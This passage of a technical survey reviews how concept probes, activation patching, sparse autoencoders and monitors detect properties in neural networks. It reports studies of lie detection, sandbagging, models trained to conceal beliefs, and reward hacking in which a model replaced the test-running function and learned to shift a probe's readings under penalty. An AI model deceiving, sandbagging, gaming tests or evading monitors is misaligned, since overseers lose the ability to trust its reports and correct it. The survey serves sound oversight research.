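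The first number alone is a poor guide to whether wheels are present, but the first minus the second is exactly 1 with wheels and 0 without. The best classifier therefore has v = (1, −1), which is 45° away from the concept's direction. The second number carries no information about wheels, but it gets a weight because subtracting it cancels the brightness in the first.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) work this out for noisier data. Let each number also have independent noise with variance σ², and let the shared noise have variance 1 and lie at an angle τ to the second axis. Among weight vectors that respond equally to the concept, the one with the least noise in its score is proportional to

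(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, the weights are (1, −0.83), about 40° from the concept. If the noise is normally distributed and half the images have wheels, the error rate is 12% with these weights, compared with 26% when reading only the first number.

The weights (1, −0.83) suit a runtime monitor but not steering, because adding them to an activation strengthens the wheel signal but also lowers the second number, which real wheels never do.

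To find a better direction, Pahde and colleagues subtract the average activation of images without the concept from the average of images with it. They call the result a *pattern-based* concept activation vector. In the example, brightness averages out, leaving (1, 0). The method also works when the numbers differ in scale. If the first number were 1,000 times larger, the concept's direction and the difference of averages would both stretch by a factor of 1,000 along that axis, but the classifier's weight would shrink by the same factor.

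Pahde and colleagues tested this on images where they controlled the concept, by adding timestamps to photographs of skin, brightening X-rays of hands or changing the parts of computer-generated birds. They found the concept's true direction by comparing each image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern-based vector was closer to the true direction than the classifier's vector, but the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. They say that classifiers may remain the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present.

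### Averages keep whatever comes with the concept

Averaging removes noise unrelated to the concept, but if most horses stand on grass, the average horse image contains grass. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' tests, pattern-based probes therefore did no better on random backgrounds, where their accuracy fell from 80.4% to 53.5%. More training data didn't help them either. If 99 of 100 horse images show grass, the remaining one barely moves the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

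*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains how to choose samples that avoid this. One of its datasets contains portraits with a watermark that is usually bold if the person is smiling and faint otherwise. Suppose that a bold watermark adds (1, 0) to the activation, a smile adds (0, 1), and 90% of people in the bold images are smiling, compared with 10% in the faint ones. The difference between the average activations for bold and faint images is then (1, 0.8), a mixture of watermark and smile that is 39° from the watermark's direction. Comparing bold and faint images in which everyone is smiling gives (1, 0), which is the watermark's direction.

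This requires enough smiling people with faint watermarks. For the concept "wheels" in trucks, it would require trucks without wheels. Delzer and Bender stress that such rare combinations are badly underrepresented in fields like medicine, where data are already scarce.

### Control tasks

Researchers who probed language models for grammar worried instead that a probe with enough capacity might learn the task from its own training labels, in which case its accuracy would reveal little about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed *control tasks* to test for this. They train one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another of the same kind to predict random labels, with every occurrence of a word given the same label. What the network has learned about grammar doesn't help predict the random labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it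 does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*.

A control task would not reveal that a horse probe is detecting grass. The activations contain information about grass, so the probe does not need to memorise, and its selectivity can be high. Control tasks test whether the information comes from the network or from the probe's training, but they do not test which concept that information is about.

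### Examples that differ only in the concept

For language models, researchers can write their own examples, so they can try to remove misleading features before training. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) call this *delineating* a concept. They collected 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of texts that copied a template's structure, one with the concept and one without. For "ambition", one pair was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this", each attributed to a speaker in the same way.

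The researchers also used a language model to check the labels, refining its instructions until it agreed with people on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. This gave between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

Pairing prevents a probe from using sentence structure to guess the label, but individual words can still reveal it. For example, "aim" is more common in texts about ambition, whatever the template. The probes' accuracy of nearly 50% at the model's input layer doesn't rule out such clues, because at that layer the probes received only the last token of the text.

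Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran control tasks. In one, they trained probes on random labels and tested them on the true ones. Accuracy was almost certain to drop, since random labels contain no information about the true ones. In a more useful check, they compressed Llama-3-8B's activations from 4,096 numbers to fewer than 80. The probes remained accurate with that few weights, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

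### Truth and deception on unfamiliar lies

Delineation needs a definition that people can apply to a text by reading it. Much of the interest in probes is in detecting deception, which depends on what the speaker believes as well as on the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo, trained a linear probe on activations from a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses in role-play scenarios, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

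Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how the released code set the probe's threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the code chose a threshold that 1% of individual tokens exceeded, instead of one that 1% of responses exceeded. With the error corrected, the same probe had a recall of 73.2%. A recall figure is therefore of little use without the details of its threshold.

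Lie-detection probes can transfer well when only the topic changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (history, geography or science) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects shared a template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template. Each subject had only 12 facts.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, changed the kind of truth as well. They trained probes on statements that were true or false by definition, by logic, as facts about the world, as facts within fiction, or as moral judgements. Probes for one kind worked well on the others. Then they tried two kinds of lying:

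- *Sycophantic lies*. The model first answers a science question, and then answers it again for a user who claims expertise and prefers another option. Switching to the user's option counts as a lie.
- *Expectation-inverted lies*. A user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then counts as the lie, because the user expects a false one.

On both, the area under the ROC curve fell to about 0.55, close to guessing. Few people would call the true statements in the second case lies, but that case still helps show what the probes detect. A probe for literal falsehood would rank the statements in the wrong order and score near 0, while a probe for departures from what the user expects would score near 1. The probes' score of about 0.55 matches neither.

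Training one probe on all the datasets together restored good performance on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction for truth exists, but that training on one kind of statement tends to find a narrower one. They recommend varied training data and warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection. The model's later training also affects probe performance. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama-70B before its chatbot training and 0.62 afterwards. Finding out whether the model uses any of these directions requires a causal test.

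In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find the more general features without collecting new kinds of lies. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Two came from a scenario in which the model trades shares on inside information and then has to report on or confirm the trade. In the third, the model *sandbags*, or deliberately does badly on a test.

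The researchers split the training activations into their 100 main directions of variation, known as principal components. For each component, they gave a language model the texts at the two extremes and had it rate how likely the contrast between them was to carry over to other situations. They then trained a probe on the 19 highest-rated components. For comparison, they also picked components using labelled examples from the test scenarios, which shows roughly how much the choice of components can achieve.

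| Test set | Ordinary probe | Components chosen by description | Components chosen with test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, leaving little to improve. The method closes 78% of the gap in one scenario and 25% in the other. A probe trained only on role-play could do much better once it had the right components (last column), so the failures were not due to missing information.

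Engineers could also use a separate probe for each type of deception instead of one general probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the wording of the system prompt used in training. The best single probe raised the area under the curve by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. On synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception often beat the baseline too, but this approach requires engineers to know which type to expect.

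*False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes for malicious requests fail to generalise, and its experiments include paraphrased instructions. The audit in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also tests generalisation, by scoring each lie probe on types of lie that were not used to build it.

### Lies that come from training

Most of these lies come from prompts. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, because lies learned in training are closer to the danger that lie detectors are meant to address. One version, for example, believes that the user is female and reasons about this privately, but denies knowing it when asked.

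On lies of this kind, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so a score of 0.52 means the probe flagged lies only 4 percentage points more often than honest answers. The area under the curve was still 0.75, so the probe's scores held some information about which answers were lies, but much of it was lost when the scores were cut at a threshold set on ordinary conversations.

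Cooney and colleagues had more success with a follow-up probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?". Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. To find out why the probes failed, they gave the original model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of through training. The Apollo probe still scored 0.5, so it could not detect this type of lie whether the secret came from the prompt or from training. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused the drop in its accuracy.

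A language model that read the private reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies where the belief was visible in that reasoning, which favours a detector that reads it.

### Deciding which examples are lies

The labels used to test a deception probe are uncertain. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise be responding to the name without trying to cause a false belief.

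Role-play is another difficulty. In one test from a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's response included a lie, along with descriptions of the agent's stiff posture and rush of adrenaline. That looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive. When the researchers asked the model who would write such prompts, its answer was often an AI safety researcher.

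A prompt can also change what a model believes. Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept saying so under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think its belief had probably changed. If so, its answers were sincere, and it would be correct for a probe not to flag them.

Labels can be wrong for simpler reasons too. One dataset labels an answer as a lie if the model answers the question correctly in neutral conditions but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answers, and its classifications differed from the labels for 34% of the answers labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. If the second model was right in all these cases, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

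Reading a model's private reasoning gives clearer labels, but only for lies that the model spells out. Cooney and colleagues describe the resulting problem as circular, because researchers must already have some way of detecting a lie to prove that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Their tests can therefore include only lies that at least one method can detect.

### What people would believe

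*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem that would remain even with perfect labels for every example people can judge. In its scenario, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The network's activations may represent that the diamond is gone, although the footage looks normal.

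To find out whether the diamond is there, people train a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions from the first network's activations. They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two reporters would fit all of these cases. One translates what the first network represents about the diamond. The other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when people are fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

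Neither more data of the same kind nor accuracy on new human-labelled examples can distinguish the two reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider several methods of favouring the first, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters, and for each method they describe a possible situation in which it fails.

Varied training data and better-chosen components help a probe detect lies that researchers already know how to label. The trained Qwen models come closer to the vault example, because the researchers know a secret that the model's answers contradict, but they still chose cases where a person could read the belief in the model's reasoning. This reliance on cases people can check matters much more for a rule about deception than for one about stop signs. Anyone can look at a photograph to see whether it shows a stop sign, but people want a deception rule for cases where they would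 not otherwise notice the deception.

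## Does the network use the concept that the probe reads?

A perfect "wheels" probe would show only that information about wheels is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can read it from the network's activations. The head might not use that information and might instead recognise trucks by the road beneath them. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

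The rule "predict(truck) implies wheels > ears" only compares how strong two concepts are in an image, although Mangal and colleagues describe a network that satisfies it as predicting trucks for the right reasons. Trucks have wheels and no ears, so a network that identified trucks by the road beneath them would still satisfy the rule on ordinary photographs, but it might miss a truck parked on grass.

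### Sensitivity to a concept direction

Kim and colleagues used concept directions to measure how sensitive a class score is to a concept. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), asks how fast the score changes as the activation moves a tiny step along the direction. For a score s, an activation z and a direction v of length 1, the sensitivity is

∇s(z) · v,

where the gradient ∇s(z) lists how fast the score changes with each number in z.

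If a network's activation has two numbers, w₁ and w₂, and its truck-minus-cat score is w₁ − w₂, the gradient of the score is (1, −1). The sensitivity is +1 along the "wheels" direction (1, 0) and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 along the "ears" direction (0.6, 0.8). A small step towards "wheels" therefore shifts the output towards "truck", and a small step towards "ears" shifts it slightly towards "cat".

The TCAV score of a concept for a class is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity to the concept. In this example the gradient is the same for every image, so "wheels" scores 100% for trucks and "ears" scores 0%. When the test uses the input to a linear head, like ResNet18's, the score can only be 0% or 100%.

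A nonzero sensitivity is weak evidence by itself, because nearly every direction has one. In the example, only directions along the line through (1, 1) have a sensitivity of zero, and an arbitrary direction such as (0.8, 0.6) has +0.2. Even a random set of images yields a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues train each vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, against different random images, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 50%. This check removed a misleading result in which "dotted" seemed important for recognising zebras.

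Even with this check, the derivative only describes what would happen if the activation moved along v, and real images may never move it that way. In the example, the sensitivity to "wheels" would still be +1 if w₁ were 0.5 for every image, with or without wheels. The derivative also covers only tiny steps, and if v mixes wheels with roads, the derivative measures sensitivity to the mixture.

Still, TCAV did well in an experiment where it was roughly known how much each network used the concept. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with written captions, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to see how much each network depended on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions relied on the picture more. The TCAV scores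 matched both patterns.

### Erasing a concept

A more direct test removes the concept and measures the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses. For a single direction v of length 1, this replaces z with z − (v · z)v.
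3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Feed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing any directions might do damage, so they also removed equally many random directions for comparison. BERT's normal accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Always guessing the most common answer | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
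|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 32% | 92% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13% | 90% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe of BERT can detect where phrases start, but the model predicts words just as well after that information is erased. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses the information in earlier layers, a possibility that erasure this late in the network cannot test. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property worsened BERT's word predictions.

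In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains the high accuracy. With the word hidden, accuracy was 57% before any erasure. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33%, while erasing phrase starts left it at 57%.

### What else does erasure remove?

Erasing one concept can damage another if their directions are not perpendicular. In the truck example, suppose an image has the activation (0.9, 0.4). Erasing "wheels" gives (0, 0.4), and the truck-minus-cat score falls from 0.5 to −0.4, so the label changes to "cat". But the reading along "ears" also falls, from 0.86 to 0.32.

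The BERT experiments had this problem on a large scale. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of them in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. To erase the 45 parts of speech, the original procedure removed 765 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. In two of the three experiments, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property, so those results were not evidence that BERT used the property.

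They then tried LEACE, a newer method that needs to remove only one direction per class. Erasing the 45 parts of speech this way reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%. This is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. But erasing the 12 broader classes reduced accuracy only to 90.2%, compared with 61.9% in the original study, so much of the original drop probably came from removing other information too.

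Even LEACE can't separate concepts that always occur together. If every truck in the data is metallic, erasing whatever predicts wheels also erases whatever predicts metal, and the control of removing random directions does not reveal this. A second control, from Elazar and colleagues, gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains its last step. After LEACE, this restored accuracy to about 97%. Recovery shows that the labels can make up for the loss, but LEACE may have erased other information too.

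If erasing a property does not damage the network's performance, that also doesn't prove the network ignores the property. LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the property, but the network might use a nonlinear trace of it.

### Replacing part of an activation

Erasure can produce activations unlike any that the network normally computes. Activation replacement, usually called activation patching, takes its values from another real input instead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

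1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved activation.
3. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

To test a single direction v, researchers replace only the part of the activation along it. If z is the current activation and z′ the saved one, the model continues with

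z + (v · z′ − v · z)v.

Makelov and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model detects whether the repeated name came first or second, and uses this to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the repeated name's position. They replaced its value with its value when the first two names are swapped, which should make the model answer "John".

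They found such a direction in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Replacing the value along this one direction after layer 8 changed 74.8% of answers to the wrong name. Other checks gave consistent results, including one showing that the components known to detect the repeated name write to this direction.

### A pathway the network does not normally use

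A successful replacement can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output always equals the third number, x.

Suppose we replace the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, while the network processes x = 1, using the value saved from x = 5. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs for x = 5. This works even though the direction leaves out the third number, the only one that normally carries x to the output, because the first number differs between the two inputs and the replacement turns that difference into a change in the second number. Makelov and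 colleagues call the first number's direction *disconnected* and the second's *dormant*.

They found something similar in GPT-2's layer 8, in a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier research had found unimportant for this task. The block's output has 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each replacement removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

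| What they replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the neuron block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole neuron block | −8% | 0.0% |

The direction in the neuron block removes almost half the preference, but most of this effect disappears without the disconnected part. Replacing the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". They also gave the block random weights and found a direction with a stronger effect. A block with random weights cannot have learned to track names, so the success of a direction found by optimization does not show that the network learned to use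 it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues defend the search for such directions and reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that real activations also vary in disconnected dimensions, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the toy network's third number, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without its disconnected part, replacing along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject this direction.

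That figure depends on whether one rescales the direction after removing its disconnected part. Wu and colleagues leave the remainder at its shorter length. Scaled back to length 1, it gives 5, but so does the misleading direction when treated the same way. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the correct one. The toy network has only one output, which makes it too simple for this test to distinguish the directions, so GPT-2 provides better evidence.

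Wu and colleagues object that changing 4.2% of answers means finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. The preference measure can also move a lot without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, on facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only work to produce one answer.

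The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the neuron block. The groups disagree mainly about what to call a direction that changes answers when someone intervenes on it but otherwise has little effect. An engineer who wants to know why the network gave an answer should not rely on such a direction. Replacing the whole component as well is an easy check, though it could mislead if the component contains two signals that normally cancel out.

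### Do sparse autoencoders find concepts that the network uses?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns without labelled examples. Each entry in its long list of numbers is a *feature*, which people or language models name afterwards. Each feature has a direction, so engineers can amplify or remove it. If the features matched the network's own concepts, they would be an attractive vocabulary for requirements.

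Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers might take as a sign of success.

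Researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B with versions whose feature directions had to stay near their random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from one feature. They did as well as the ordinary ones (0.73 against 0.72) on a causal test, in which changing features should make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

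These comparisons are less damaging than they look. "Near" means a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which lets a feature have a component of up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restricted features could still learn a lot. The causal score was 0.57 to 0.62 with completely fixed random directions and 0.72 to 0.74 after full training, so training does help, but random directions do surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

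Simple probes are also hard to beat. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes or random baselines on practical tasks. Simple methods also beat them at steering on the AxBench benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut that finding. They chose sparse autoencoder features by how well the features matched the topic tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, but less well than asking the model to mention the topic. Features chosen this way can therefore be useful for steering, but choosing them requires labels, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

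Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested whether sparse features allow more precise changes than a single concept direction, using refusal of harmful requests as the example. When they weakened refusal in Gemma-2-9B, sparse features at one layer seemed more effective than a refusal direction applied at all layers, for the same total change in the activations. But when they applied the refusal direction at that one layer too, it was more effective than the features. In larger and different models, they compared the features only with the all-layer direction, so the advantage they report there may also depend on the comparison.

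Strengthening refusal is the more useful case for safety. Without intervention, Gemma-2-9B complied with 91% of the harmful requests in the test. Using the refusal direction to reduce this to 30% lowered the model's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K by about 3 points, while using sparse features to achieve the same reduction lowered it by about 19. The features needed a smaller change to the activations, but Luo and colleagues caution that a small change can still affect many computations.

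### Which requirements need a causal test?

A monitor that flags dangerous inputs may not need a causal test. If a probe reliably detects requests for help with a weapon, its alarms are useful even if the model never uses the concept that the probe reads. The monitor's usefulness depends on how accurate the probe is on the inputs that the monitor receives.

For a rule about behaviour, such as "never steer hard left when the road bends right", whether the network uses the concept matters only for inputs that the proof does not cover. To test whether it does, engineers could replace the "bends right" part of an activation with the value from a similar straight road and check that the steering changes as it should.

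For steering, the relevant experiment is to intervene on the model, measure the side effects, and compare the results with those of an equally strong change at the same layer. The intervention can work through a normally inactive pathway, as long as it reliably produces the desired behaviour. However, its success doesn't show how the model behaves without steering.

A claim about why a network gives an output needs the most evidence. To show that a network recognises trucks by their wheels, engineers could use TCAV to find candidate layers and then replace the "wheels" value with one from a similar truck whose wheels are hidden. If the claim is right, the truck score should fall, and replacing the whole component should have a similar effect. Engineers could also erase the wheel information to test whether the network can still recognise trucks without it. If it can, it may have other evidence,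 such as the shape of the cab, and engineers should claim only that wheels contribute, not that the network depends on them.

Claims that something is absent are even harder to support. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing can behave the same as a model without one. They conclude that claims of absence need internal evidence. But an erasure or replacement experiment tests only the chosen direction, and a model could represent its objective in another way.

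## What happens when a model is trained or steered to satisfy the requirement?

Erasing or replacing a concept tests an existing network. If the network breaks a requirement too often, developers can train it further, rewarding it for satisfying the requirement. For the truck rule, they could keep training ResNet18 until "wheels" is stronger than "ears" in every image it labels as a truck. But they can only reward the probe's reading, which can improve without the network relying more on wheels for its answers.

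### Where the pressure comes from

Developers can make a probe less reliable in several ways, some of them unintended:

- They can add the probe's score to the training loss. Training then calculates how each weight in the encoder affects the score and adjusts the weights to improve it. This is the most direct pressure on the reading.
- They can make the score part of a reward. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, each output earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The probe only supplies a number, and no gradient passes through it.
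- They can train several models and keep one that passes the probe's test. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of bad models. If developers make 20 attempts and all 20 models are bad, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.
- They can steer the model while it runs. The weights stay the same, but a search for an activation that the probe accepts can end at one where the probe is wrong.
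- They can fine-tune the model for an unrelated purpose. Nobody is optimizing the probe's reading, but the activations change and the probe does not.

Steering also has limits unrelated to false readings. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors extracted from prompts about writing style had much less effect on summaries and emails. Combining more vectors weakened the intended traits and made the text less coherent, which is a problem for any requirement involving several concepts.

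### Learning from the violations a probe misses

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 violate a requirement, and a probe catches 95 of the 100. Developers discard those 95 and train the next model on the rest. Only 5 of the remaining 905 outputs (0.6%) are violations, so the requirement seems almost satisfied. But the only violations the next model learns from are the five that the probe missed.

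The outcome depends on why the probe missed the five violations. If the probe misses violations at random, the five resemble the other 95, and it should catch about 95% of the next model's violations too. If the five share a feature that the probe cannot detect, the next model's violations will mostly be of that kind.

The problem grows if training rewards violations more than compliant outputs. Suppose there are 5 undetected violations for every 900 compliant outputs, and each round of training doubles the number of violations. After seven rounds there are 640, which is 42% of all outputs, and the probe catches none of them. Its 95% catch rate was correct only for the first model's outputs.

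### A penalty that did not stop reward hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested monitors on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with a loophole.

| Task | What earned reward | Loophole |
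|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model could replace the function that ran the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient | Agreeing with whatever the patient suggested |
| Short biographies | Number of facts, share of them that were true, and quality | Adding many facts, true or not |

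The experiments used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, trained on other datasets, that read the activations of the model in training. The other was a *judge*, a larger language model that scored the outputs for signs of reward hacking. Each experiment was repeated ten times with the training data in a different order.

In the first experiments on the programming task, models lost points whenever the monitor raised an alarm. Most runs still ended either in reward hacking, meaning that more responses exploited the loophole than were correct, or in a collapse in correct answers. Models trained against the probe ended up slightly worse at programming than before training, while those trained against the judge were slightly better but still far below models trained without the loophole.

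At first, the models exploited the probe's existing errors. Models can also learn to change what probes read, and in this study an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause this.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. The errors of such a monitor have no pattern for a model to learn. An undetected hack earns 3.5 points, and the penalty of 3 reduces that to 0.5. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns on average

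0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 if it succeeds, which happened about 35% of the time when hacking began. It loses 3 in the 10% of cases where the monitor is wrong, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore gets more reward. For a monitor that is right 70% of the time, the same calculation favours hacking, by 1.4 to 0.65. Yet the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. This is strong evidence that the pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number.

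Accuracy before training was also a poor guide for choosing a judge. Four judges scored about the same before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

A probe trained on the same task did better. Wong and colleagues collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them and repeated those runs with the probe as the monitor. None of the three ended in hacking, and the probe's readings did not drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but its score for the same text was 0.32 lower on the trained model than on the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers who looked only at the model's behaviour would not have known that the probe was becoming unreliable.

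### Changing how the monitor is used

A light penalty may not outweigh the reward from a hack, while a heavy one can lead the model to learn mainly to improve the monitor's score. In the programming task, runs ended in hacking less often when the monitor had more influence on the reward, but the probe's readings drifted more. With the heaviest penalty, set in proportion to the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into incorrect answers.

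Developers can also leave flagged outputs out of training instead of penalizing them. Wong and colleagues call this method *screening*. The probe's readings did not drift under screening, but reward hacking still occurred through outputs the probe missed, as in the example with five missed violations. Screening with a judge did not help.

Even without a monitor, fewer runs ended in hacking when the problems were easier. All unmonitored runs on the standard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set. Before training, the model could solve 20% of the standard set and 49% of the easiest. Easier problems probably reduce hacking because honest work earns a reward more often.

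Wong and colleagues then applied these findings to the other two tasks. They made both monitors more sensitive, used easier problems, switched the probe from penalties to screening, and chose a more capable judge. The programming results above are shares of training runs, but the figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of responses that exploit the loophole, compared with training without a monitor.

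| Monitor | Medical questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, simple penalty | No reduction | No reduction |
| Probe, improved design | −22.4 | −9 |
| Judge, simple penalty | Some reduction | No reduction |
| Judge, improved design | −23.2 | −86.2 |

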